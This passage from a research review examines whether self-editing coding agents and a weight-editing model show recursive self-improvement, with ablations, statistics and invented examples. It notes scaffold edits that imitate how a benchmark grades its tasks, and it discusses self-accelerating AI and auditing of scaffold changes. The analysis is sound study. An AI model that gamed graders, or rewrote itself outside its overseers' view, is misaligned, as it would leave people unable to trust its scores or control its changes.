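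All three models attempted the 89 tasks that the edits came from. A file of solutions to those tasks would also transfer to any model that could read it. AHE's edits are much more general than that. For instance, its main tool looks through files near each command for hints about what the task requires. But some of the lessons and the forced final check imitate how the benchmark grades its tasks, which might help every model on Terminal-Bench without helping any of them elsewhere.

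The SWE-bench result comes closer to testing the claim that the scaffold contains "general engineering experience". The gain of 0.4 points is two issues out of 500, which is no evidence of better repairs. But the agent used 12% fewer tokens per attempt than with the original scaffold, and a reduction of that size would make the new scaffold worth keeping even if accuracy stayed the same.

On held-out Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, Wang and colleagues found no gain from AHE at all. Their experiment differed from the original in ways that could matter:

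- **Benchmark version.** Edits that worked around faulty tasks in version 2 would lose their value once version 2.1 had repaired those tasks.
- **Retrieval.** The original system begins by writing skills from its framework's source code and public material about coding agents, whereas Wang and colleagues switched its online search off.
- **Split.** The original search used all 89 tasks for both editing and scoring, while Wang and colleagues kept some of them back for the final test.

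Their search was also half as long. The split should count most because it is the only one of these differences that tests for overfitting to the search tasks. *Turbo Harness* reports a similar result for another system. On 44 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the Meta-Harness scaffold scored 50.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while two scaffolds designed by people scored 50.9% and 52.3%. AHE's held-out test was small, so the claim of general experience could still be right, but so far the evidence for it comes mainly from tasks the editor had already seen.

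Nobody has yet reported results for AHE's scaffold with a new model on new tasks. A direct test would be to evolve the scaffold on part of Terminal-Bench 2.1, freeze it, and run it on the rest with several model families, with and without the retrieved skills.

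## Whether retained changes make the agent better at improving itself

An agent may get better at solving tasks without getting better at rewriting its own scaffold. The WikiTextFetch tool in HarnessX helped the solver read Wikipedia, but it didn't make the next edit easier to write. A system can therefore have a large carried-forward gain even if its editing never improves. *Recursive self-improvement* also requires the retained changes to make later changes better.

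### The same-start test

The most direct check is to give the old and new versions of an agent the same scaffold and let each of them edit it. Both editors use the same model, read the same logs and have the same budget. Let *B* be the starting scaffold and *Q*(*E*, *B*) the scaffold that editor *E* turns it into. Averaged over many editing sessions, the editor's held-out gain is

$$\Gamma(E) = S(M, Q(E,B), D_{\text{new}}, b) - S(M, B, D_{\text{new}}, b),$$

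and the recursive part is the difference between the two versions as editors:

$$R = \Gamma(C_T) - \Gamma(C_0).$$

Suppose the starting scaffold solves 50% of held-out tasks. It solves 54% on average after the old version of the agent edits it, and 56% after the new version does. The old version adds 4 points and the new one adds 6, so the recursive part of the gain, which comes from the agent getting better at editing, is 2 points.

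This is a small crossed design in which the two editors are versions of one agent. Each observation is a whole editing session, since a second session would produce different edits. If the gains from separate sessions have a standard deviation of 4 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 4^2}{2^2} \approx 63$$

sessions per editor. With a standard deviation of 2 points, 16 are enough. The experiments below ran between one and five searches per condition.

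If the starting scaffold *B* is the agent's own original scaffold, the new version can copy its tools into *B* and get credit for discoveries made before the test began. Such copying is less useful if *B* was built for a different kind of task. A later version also usually has a larger archive of logs to learn from. If it reads more logs than the old version does, its edits may be better only because it has better evidence.

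### Why successive gains mislead

This test is needed because the trend in gains along a lineage doesn't show whether the editor is improving. An improving editor can produce shrinking gains, because each round leaves fewer failures to fix, and gains can grow even if the editor never improves. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an agent as a list of parts, some of them faulty, and assume that it solves a task only if all the parts the task needs are sound. With *L* parts, *d* faults and *k* parts needed per task, the success rate is ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)ᵏ.

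The table compares two invented agents. The first starts at 50%, and its editor fixes a growing share of the remaining failures. The second has 20 parts, five of them faulty, and needs three parts per task, so it starts at 42.2%. Its editor repairs one fault per round.

| Round | Improving editor: failures fixed | Improving editor: gain | Unchanging editor: faults left | Unchanging editor: gain |
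|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10.0 points | 4 | 9.0 points |
| 2 | 22% | 8.8 | 3 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 24% | 7.5 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 26% | 6.2 | 1 | 12.8 |

Someone who saw only the gains would pick the wrong agent as the recursive one.

Both patterns occur with ELITE, the system that makes several independent edits to one parent and merges the compatible ideas. In a run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first accepted version raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four accepted versions together added only 5.0 percentage points. With Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting scaffold, the first accepted version solved one more task than the original, the next two together solved four more, and the last three together solved another two.

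In the DeepSeek run, the system wrote the version that scored 81.7% before any change had been accepted, so a better ability to edit itself can't explain the first 21.7 of the 26.7 points gained. Six of the seven trial versions from that step scored between 76.7% and 83.3%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is beneficial. Real agents cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark tests and an archive of earlier versions instead.

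Their search begins with one simple coding agent. It has a command line and a file editor that can only view and overwrite whole files. Each of 80 iterations produces one new agent:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The software draws a parent at random from the archive. If agent *i* solves a share αᵢ of its tasks and has *nᵢ* working children, its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

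2. **Choosing a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a failed task along with the hidden tests and their results. It then describes one general improvement to the agent.
3. **Writing the change.** The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. **Testing the child.** The child attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench Verified, the second stage has 50 tasks. A child that solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two then goes on to a total of 200.

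An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12. Weak agents with few children therefore still become parents. Every child that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks. If the agents scored the same on the 50 search tasks in the full run, their score on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%.

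The changes also helped on a benchmark that wasn't used in the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original. The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. Some of the improvement probably comes from extra computation, because the evolved agents make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. These results measure how well the agents solve tasks, so they don't show whether the agents became better at improving themselves.

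### What the fixed-editor ablation shows

To test the value of self-editing, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a search in which the original agent wrote every change. They also varied how the search chose parents. These are the best scores from each search, measured on the search tasks:

| Search | Who writes the changes | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no search | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
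| Full system | The parent | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | The original agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent | The latest | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed editor achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. At face value, recursion accounts for the remaining 11 and 10 points, or about two-fifths of each gain.

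That estimate is uncertain. A SWE-bench search takes about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeated searches only for the full system on Polyglot. Those three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. If fixed-editor searches vary as much, the gap between that average and the single fixed-editor score of 28% has a *p*-value of about 0.04. But three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and fixed-editor searches may vary more.

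The greedy search did almost as badly as the fixed-editor search, even though its agents could edit themselves. The greedy search imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a 2025 system that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as the first coding agent to edit its own full codebase. Without an archive, self-editing achieved almost nothing. Removing the archive lowers the SWE-bench score by 27 points, and keeping the editor fixed lowers it by 11. These losses total 38 points, more than the whole gain. The two features therefore depend on each other, and two-fifths of the gain cannot be credited to recursion alone.

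A more direct sign of better editing is the share of children that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, this was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed editor, or about 41 and 26 children out of 80. If the children were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the share was also 32.5% in the search without an archive, where the editor did change. Letting an agent edit itself therefore doesn't guarantee more reliable edits, particularly if it has to build on its latest version even when that version is faulty.

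In the Polyglot search, o3-mini solved the tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the solver, it solved 33.3% of the tasks with the evolved scaffold and 32.0% with the original. So the scaffold hardly improved the coding of the model that did the editing, at least on these exercises. Their argument for recursion assumes that better coding means better self-editing. Perhaps the evolved scaffold helped Claude work on a large codebase, which Polyglot's mostly single-file exercises don't test. If it didn't, the 10-point advantage over the fixed editor needs another explanation.

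Even if the advantage is real, it may come from a few early repairs. The original agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, and its descendants gained tools for viewing line ranges and replacing exact text. Such tools should make every later edit easier, which is recursion in the sense used here, but an agent can only fix that problem once. The evolved editor may also use more computation over the same number of iterations, for example by writing several candidates for each edit.

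Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, interpret the result more favourably but run no new experiments. They argue that a fixed editor cannot explain the result because the fixed-editor search was not competitive. However, that search did produce most of the gain. They also set four criteria for what they call recursive self-design, and the Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four. The fourth requires only that retained versions can serve as starting points for later rounds, so a system could meet it without getting better at editing.

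### Judging an agent by its descendants

A low-scoring version can still have high-scoring descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search, the best agent's lineage includes two versions that scored below their parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) identify a general mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its *metaproductivity*, their term for its potential for self-improvement. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested AHE.) Their system therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

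*Clade metaproductivity* aggregates the task performance of a version's descendants. To estimate it during a search, the system adds up the successes *s* and failures *f* of the version and all its descendants so far. It then draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+s),\; \kappa(1+f)\big)$$

for each version and edits the one with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, favours successful clades but still tries those with little data. A larger κ makes the draws less random.

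In this invented example, each agent attempts 20 tasks:

| Agent | Its own successes | Its two children's successes | Clade total | Estimate with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 and 5 | 19 of 60 | 32% |
| B | 8 | 12 and 11 | 31 of 60 | 52% |

A scores higher than B, but B's descendants do much better. With these numbers, the system would choose B over A about 99% of the time.

The search also separates testing from editing. It creates a new version only when the number of existing versions is at most *N*^α, where *N* is the number of task attempts so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, for example, the search can create a new version after 100 attempts only if the tree has 15 or fewer. Otherwise, it tests an existing version on another task. It again chooses the version with a Beta draw, but bases the draw on that version's own results.

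*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true clade metaproductivity is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real search has only an estimate of it, based on the descendants the search happened to create.

This estimate is useful for deciding which version to edit next, but it doesn't measure editing skill. Children inherit their parent's code, so a strong agent that makes useless edits will still have strong descendants. Suppose one agent and its children all score 60%, while another agent scores 40% and its children score 55%. The first agent has the better clade, even though only the second agent's edits raised the score. Subtracting the parent's score would help, but it would again favor weak agents, which have more room to improve.

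Ren and colleagues compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine on their 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both used about 800 task attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine made about 59 edits and finished in 15.7 hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 25 edits and took 43.2 hours. Over three searches each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, a difference of one task.

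Neither gain carried over well to other benchmarks:

| System | SWE-bench Pro (search tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +26.7 points | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |

Hostility to the Huxley-Gödel Machine is an unlikely explanation, because several of its developers co-authored this comparison. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the method gained 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8.0 on Polyglot, though from only one search. The size of the transfer evidently depends on the model. The Verified and Polyglot scores also seem to come from about 50 tasks each, so differences of a few points may be noise.

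### Better evidence for the editor

The Mendel Gödel Machine uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method for choosing which version to edit, and changes what the editor reads before it edits. Its two predecessors show the editor a single attempt at a single task. Liu, Liu and colleagues add two kinds of comparison:

- **One agent on two tasks.** If an agent fails on both for the same reason, the problem is probably in its scaffold and not peculiar to either task.
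- **Two agents on one task.** If one succeeds and the other fails, the editor can look for what the successful agent did differently and adapt it to the other's code.

The system also assigns agents more often to tasks that another agent has failed, which produces more such pairs without extra attempts. Each child inherits one agent's code. When comparing two agents, the editor borrows an approach from the second but doesn't copy its files.

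Liu, Liu and colleagues justify these comparisons with the model of faulty parts. A single failed task shows only that at least one of the *k* parts it needs is faulty. If two tasks fail for the same reason, the fault must be in a part that both need. The editor then has fewer parts to choose from and is more likely to change the right one. They prove that this raises the chance of a successful repair, provided the comparison does point to a shared cause.

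In the simulations, all edits use the same amount of resources, and the chance of a successful repair depends on the evidence. The agents keep improving, and improve faster with better evidence, even though the editor never becomes more skilful. A faster search therefore doesn't require the agent to get better at improving itself.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main comparison is with the Darwin and Huxley systems, whose editors also change, so it can show the value of comparing attempts but not how much an evolving editor adds.

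ELITE's editor reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits with the reasons for them, but has no task results. When it merged the trial versions in one run, it used the main idea from 25 of 41 eligible proposals. In one case, it combined a tool that returned a command's complete output with one that reported whether the command had succeeded.

Ren and colleagues tested seven alternatives to parts of this design, but none kept the original agent as the editor throughout. The simple checks that the code runs mattered most. Without them, the average over three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the original agent's 62.7%. When the system instead tested the seven trial versions on tasks and kept the best, it scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the original agent's 64.0%. That comparison is a single run, but it fits what we would expect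 if selection favours edits that suit the search tasks.

### Learning from the work of editing

In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) let the agent learn from its own editing. After each session, the system stores the editor's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the changes to the code. The next editor reads the two latest records and revises its own scaffold. It may run local checks but sees no benchmark tasks or scores.

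The search has two lineages that share their records. The instructions for one emphasise new capabilities, and those for the other emphasise adapting when a plan fails. The initial agent is a modified version of the one from the Darwin Gödel Machine. After ten generations, Yang and colleagues tested the final agent from each lineage without picking a winner, so neither the winner's curse nor fitting to search tasks can inflate the scores. Larger models wrote the edits and smaller ones from the same families did the tasks. These are the average scores of the two final agents:

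| Benchmark | GPT-5.6: original | GPT-5.6: evolved | DeepSeek V4: original | DeepSeek V4: evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0% | 76.2% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8% | 50.0% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

All six gains are positive, and they average about 4.6 points. The evolved agents using DeepSeek also cost less to run on all three benchmarks, so a larger running budget doesn't explain their gains.

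Some changes were useful mainly for later edits. In generation 6, one GPT lineage wrote a tool for reading long session records. In generation 7, it used that tool to study the other lineage's record and copy its text-search tool. The record reader could still return too much text at once, so the next generation limited its output. Yang and colleagues checked 269 benchmark tasks and found that the final agents never used the record reader but used the text-search tool on 8.6% of tasks. The retained record reader had thus helped with a later edit, which added a tool that the agents used in ordinary work.

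To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues ran a fixed-editor control. The initial agent wrote all the edits, but it could still read the records, and each lineage kept its changes. A second control let the editor evolve but withheld the records. They tested the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Search | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no search | 75.0% | 81.7% |
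| Evolving editor, no records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Fixed editor, with records | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Evolving editor, with records | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The evolving editor's advantage over the fixed one is 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 with DeepSeek. In each case the two final agents made 240 attempts in total, so these differences are four and seven tasks. The advantage averages 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points if the attempts are independent and succeed at the rates in the table, or 1.3 if the real noise is half as large. Neither standard error accounts for the different edits a second search would produce. Each condition had only one search per model, so the results are compatible with a small recursive effect or none. Yang and colleagues call for more independent searches.

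### Moving the editor to a new kind of task

In all these systems, people design at least part of the improvement procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses a fixed prompt about coding to choose each change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the task-solving code and the editing code into one program and lets the editing code rewrite both. In the main experiments, though, the method for choosing parents remained fixed.

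The experiment used five searches per method, each on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated robot. On held-out tests, the median score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. When the editor was kept fixed, the final medians were 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on the robot task. The evolving editor therefore accounts for all of the gain on paper review and about half of it on the robot task. The reported *p*-values are below 0.05, but an exact two-sided signed-rank test on five pairs of runs can't give a *p*-value below 0.0625.

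A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had rewritten for these tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348. The evolving editor's lead over this version is not statistically significant, but the editor worked without that human customisation.

The next experiment comes closest to the same-start test. It freezes an editor from one of the finished searches and has it produce up to 50 new agents for grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, a task not used in the earlier searches. The measure, *improvement@50*, is the gain in held-out test score from the starting agent to the best new agent, which is chosen by its score on separate validation tasks. Because the editor can't change during the 50 attempts, the result reflects the skill it already had.

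The original editor's median gain was 0.0. Editors from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine also gained roughly nothing, so whatever they had learned about editing did not help with maths grading. The hyperagents produced large gains. They brought their own task-solving code as well as their editing code, so the comparison did not start from a common scaffold, but a further ablation indicated that nearly all the benefit came from the editing code.

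This table compares the evidence for better editing across the six systems:

| System | Did the editor change? | Fixed-editor control | Were the test tasks held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, except for the step that chooses the change | Yes, but scored on search tasks | Only in the transfer tests and most of full Polyglot |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes | No; Ren and colleagues compare it with other evolving systems | In the transfer tests |
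| Mendel Gödel Machine | Yes | No; the main comparison is with other evolving systems | In the transfer tests |
| ELITE | The agent's code did, within a fixed procedure | None among the seven ablations | In the transfer tests |
| SelfSearch | Yes | Yes, one search per model | Yes |
| Hyperagents | Yes, including how it chooses changes | Yes, five searches | Yes |

*Hyperagents* has the strongest evidence of the six, but its starting point may exaggerate the effect. The first maths grader scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, and the first paper reviewer had failed for the same reason. An editor that had learned to check the output format in the earlier search could therefore greatly improve the grader just by applying that check. This would still be a transferable editing skill, though a narrow one. The evolved editors had also added a lasting memory and a way to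 track the performance of earlier versions, which could help with many kinds of task. Starting from a grader that already answered in the required format would show how much those additions help.

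## The evidence needed to claim recursive self-improvement

An editor that has learned to check output formats can use that skill in every later edit. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and people use the term in conflicting ways.

### Definitions in use

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. According to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This one result meets some definitions of recursive self-improvement and fails others:

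| Definition | Example of its use | Does the 26% figure meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes in any way to improving AI | Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk | Yes |
| Gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Unclear, because the figure counts work and not its results |
| The feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | Nathan Lambert | Not shown |
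| AI systems build their successors without people | Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* | No, because people supervise the work |

Most of these examples come from notes that two economists wrote for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do (METR, 2026). By the broadest definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, because developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that can build their own successors entirely.

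*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position, close to the definition in the previous section. The loop can be a single program rewriting itself, or it can include people, several agents, automated tests and computers, as long as one cycle's improvements help to produce the next. Greater AI participation isn't enough to show that they do.

To avoid the confusion, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They treat automation separately, because even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down as good ideas may become harder to find.

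### Five claims in order of strength

For agents that edit their scaffolds, the evidence can support five increasingly strong claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| The score rose | New runs of the first and last versions, with enough attempts to rule out luck | A lucky run, or picking the best of many versions |
| A retained change caused the rise | The same model and budget for both versions, and a gain that disappears when the change is removed | Extra attempts or a model upgrade |
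| The gain carries over to new tasks | Tests on tasks that influenced neither the edits nor the choice of version | Stored solutions, or tricks that suit one benchmark |
| The agent edits better | Many sessions in which the old and new versions edit the same starting scaffold | Better inherited code, or more logs to learn from |
| Its editing keeps getting better over generations | The same comparison between later versions, with a fixed model and a record of everything people changed | One early repair, or human help during the run |

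An agent could get better at editing scaffolds without solving more tasks itself. But the evidence for this still comes from the scaffolds it produces, so their gains have to be tested to see whether they are due to luck, whether the edits caused them, and whether they carry over.

The last claim needs more than a comparison between the first and last editors. Suppose each of two invented systems produces four new versions of its editor, and researchers let every version edit the same starting scaffold. The numbers are the points that each version adds on held-out tasks:

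| System | Original editor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated improvement | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| One early repair | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In both systems, version 4 is a better editor than the original. But in the system with one early repair, such as a tool for replacing single lines, editing ability did not improve after version 1. Comparing version 4 with version 1 distinguishes the systems, because the difference is zero in this system and 6 points in the other. If the gains from separate editing sessions have a standard deviation of 4 points, about seven sessions per version give an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference.

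People always supply at least the tasks, the grader and the computers, so the evidence needs to show whether they changed anything during the run. If someone repairs a faulty grader in generation 6, the researchers need to rescore the earlier versions with the repaired grader. If an agent downloads a scaffold that people wrote, the resulting improvement also came from people. If someone upgrades the model mid-run, the researchers need to test each model with both scaffolds.

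### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 change its own weights without training. These edits change the model rather than a scaffold, but they are much easier to trace than ordinary retraining because each one is a short program that a person can read and undo.

A session begins with a report on how the model did on practice maths problems. The model then writes Python code that reads and changes a copy of its weights. It can run itself up to 20 times, to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds or to inspect its internal states. The software blocks the calculations that training normally uses. Before the model decides whether to submit an edit, the software tests it on reserved practice problems.

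Fan and colleagues report all of the first eight sessions run under these rules. They tested the submitted edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model scored 57.2%.

| Session | Decision | Held-out accuracy | Gain over the original model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | 57.8% | +0.5 points | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | Submitted | 61.3% | +4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
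| 3 to 7 | Withdrew | – | – | – |
| 8 | Submitted | 63.8% | +6.6 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

Fan and colleagues write that over these sessions the model's accuracy "only rises". Their graph rises because each submitted edit replaces the previous one as "the model in use". But every session started from the original weights, with the original model as editor, and differed only in its random seed. Session 8 didn't build on session 2, and nobody has tested the two edits together. Three independent results fall in ascending order by chance one time in six, so the upward trend is almost no evidence that the model got better at editing itself.

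The evidence for the individual edits is much stronger. The interval for session 8 is far from zero, and both versions had the same problems, seeds and token limit, so the edit very probably caused the gain. The held-out problems came from the same pool as the practice problems, so the result is evidence of a gain on new maths problems but not on new kinds of task.

The session 8 edit raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop slightly larger than the gain in accuracy. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. A simple rule that interrupts such loops might achieve much of the same gain, so it would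 be a useful comparison.

Fan and colleagues leave further rounds to future work. Starting a new session from the session 8 weights would show whether the gains accumulate. Accumulated gains alone wouldn't establish recursion, since an editor that never improves could also find two useful edits. Establishing recursion would also require having the original model and the session 8 model each edit the original weights, then comparing the results.

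The software could probably support this test with little change, because it already lets one model edit another. In another experiment, the original model partly repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten some weights with noise. The copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

The eight sessions gained 1.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, if a withdrawn edit counts as zero. An experiment would need about 52 sessions for each of two editors to have an 80% chance of detecting that one editor's average gain is twice as large as the other's. At three hours per session on one GPU, that is roughly 310 GPU-hours before the final tests.

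Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew its edits after breaking itself, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Editing one's own weights therefore seems to require some general ability, though each of these results comes from a single session. The 27-billion-parameter model's gain of 6.6 points in maths doesn't show that it became better at editing its own weights.

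### Continued and accelerating improvement

An agent can keep getting better at improving itself without its progress accelerating. Let *A* be a measure of ability that has no upper limit, and suppose that progress depends on ability as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{e}.$$

The exponent *e* is an elasticity. If ability rises by 1%, the speed of progress rises by about *e*%. Starting from *A* = 1, the equation gives these values:

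| Strength of feedback | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 1.5 | Time 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0 (none) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| *e* = 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| *e* = 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| *e* = 1.5 | 1 | 4.0 | 16 | 400 |

With *e* = 0.5, a more able system makes faster absolute progress, so there is feedback, but its percentage growth rate falls. With *e* = 1, growth is exponential. The growth rate keeps rising only when *e* is above 1, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by self-sustaining acceleration. With *e* = 1.5, ability becomes infinite at time 2, which meets their definition of an intelligence explosion. No real system could follow the equation to infinity, since the elasticity would fall as the system ran into limits.

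Such limits can make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one step uses to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much computing power, and further work on that step saves very little more. Progress slows again unless AI can also improve the other step.

To show acceleration, researchers would have to measure progress over time while holding people, computing power and data constant. A series of better and better editors is evidence of continued improvement, but not of acceleration.

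### Why gains shrink on a capped score

Most of the systems discussed so far report a percentage of tasks solved, which can't exceed 100%. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) work out what such a cap implies for an agent that keeps revising its work. Let *V*₀ be the starting quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and η*ₜ* the average gain in round *t*, which they assume is always positive. The gains can't add up to more than the room left:

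$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0.$$

If infinitely many positive gains have a finite sum, they must shrink toward zero. An agent that starts at 40%, for example, has 60 points left to gain, so it can gain five points or more in at most 12 rounds. The gains don't have to shrink in every round. In the previous section's invented example, the agent that repaired one fault per round had growing gains for four rounds, and its score stayed below 100%.

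The proof uses only the cap, so it applies equally to an agent whose editing never improves and to one whose editing improves without limit. In this invented example, an agent's underlying ability grows by 1, then 2, then 4 units, and its score is 1/(1 + *e*^−ability), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms:

| Generation | Ability | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | – |
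| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 3 | 95.3% | 22.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 99.9% | 4.7 |

Benchmark scores are capped at 100%, so gains can shrink near the top even while an agent's ability is accelerating. A flattening benchmark curve therefore can't rule out recursive self-improvement. Researchers could switch to harder tasks before scores get close to the cap, or use a measure without one, such as a chess rating or the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

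Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also show that if the gain in every round stays above some fixed amount, quality must grow without bound. A score with a maximum of 1 can't do that. An agent that started at 40% and gained at least two points per round would reach the maximum within 30 rounds. Unbounded growth therefore requires a measure with no maximum, and they acknowledge that an open-ended goal might have none.

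Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues focus their main argument on agents whose model stays fixed. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can let an agent make changes it couldn't make before, and that the model's weights still limit how far it can improve. If both assumptions hold, the agent will eventually stop improving, but its progress could speed up before then. Safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so the researchers want auditors to track scaffold changes as well.

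The recommendation is sensible even if the ceiling turns out to matter little in practice. Some of the chess agents wrote engines that played much better than the model did when it picked the moves itself. A scaffold could in principle contain code that trains another model. If the ceiling covers everything a model could build, it might be too high to offer much reassurance.

### Fifty-five issues and 401 coding sessions

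To see whether revision levels off in practice, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 GitHub issues. They used two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and varied what the agent learned about its previous attempt. With five runs per condition, this came to 1,650 runs. The table shows the average rise in each task's best score so far, where the score is the share of tests passed:

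| Model | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 | Gain in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 9.7 points | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

The gains shrink, but the experiment's design would produce some of that decline anyway. The loop stopped as soon as a task passed, so solved tasks added no gain in later rounds. The remaining tasks were also harder. Running all four rounds on every task would remove the first problem, and following the same set of tasks throughout would remove the second.

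More importantly, the agent was revising its solutions, not its scaffold. It kept no changes that could have made it a better editor, so even a perfectly measured decline would be little evidence about scaffold evolution. The experiment does show why scoring software needs to be checked. When the researchers first tested theirs on patches known to be correct, it rejected 23 of 50, and they had to repair it and choose a new set of tasks.

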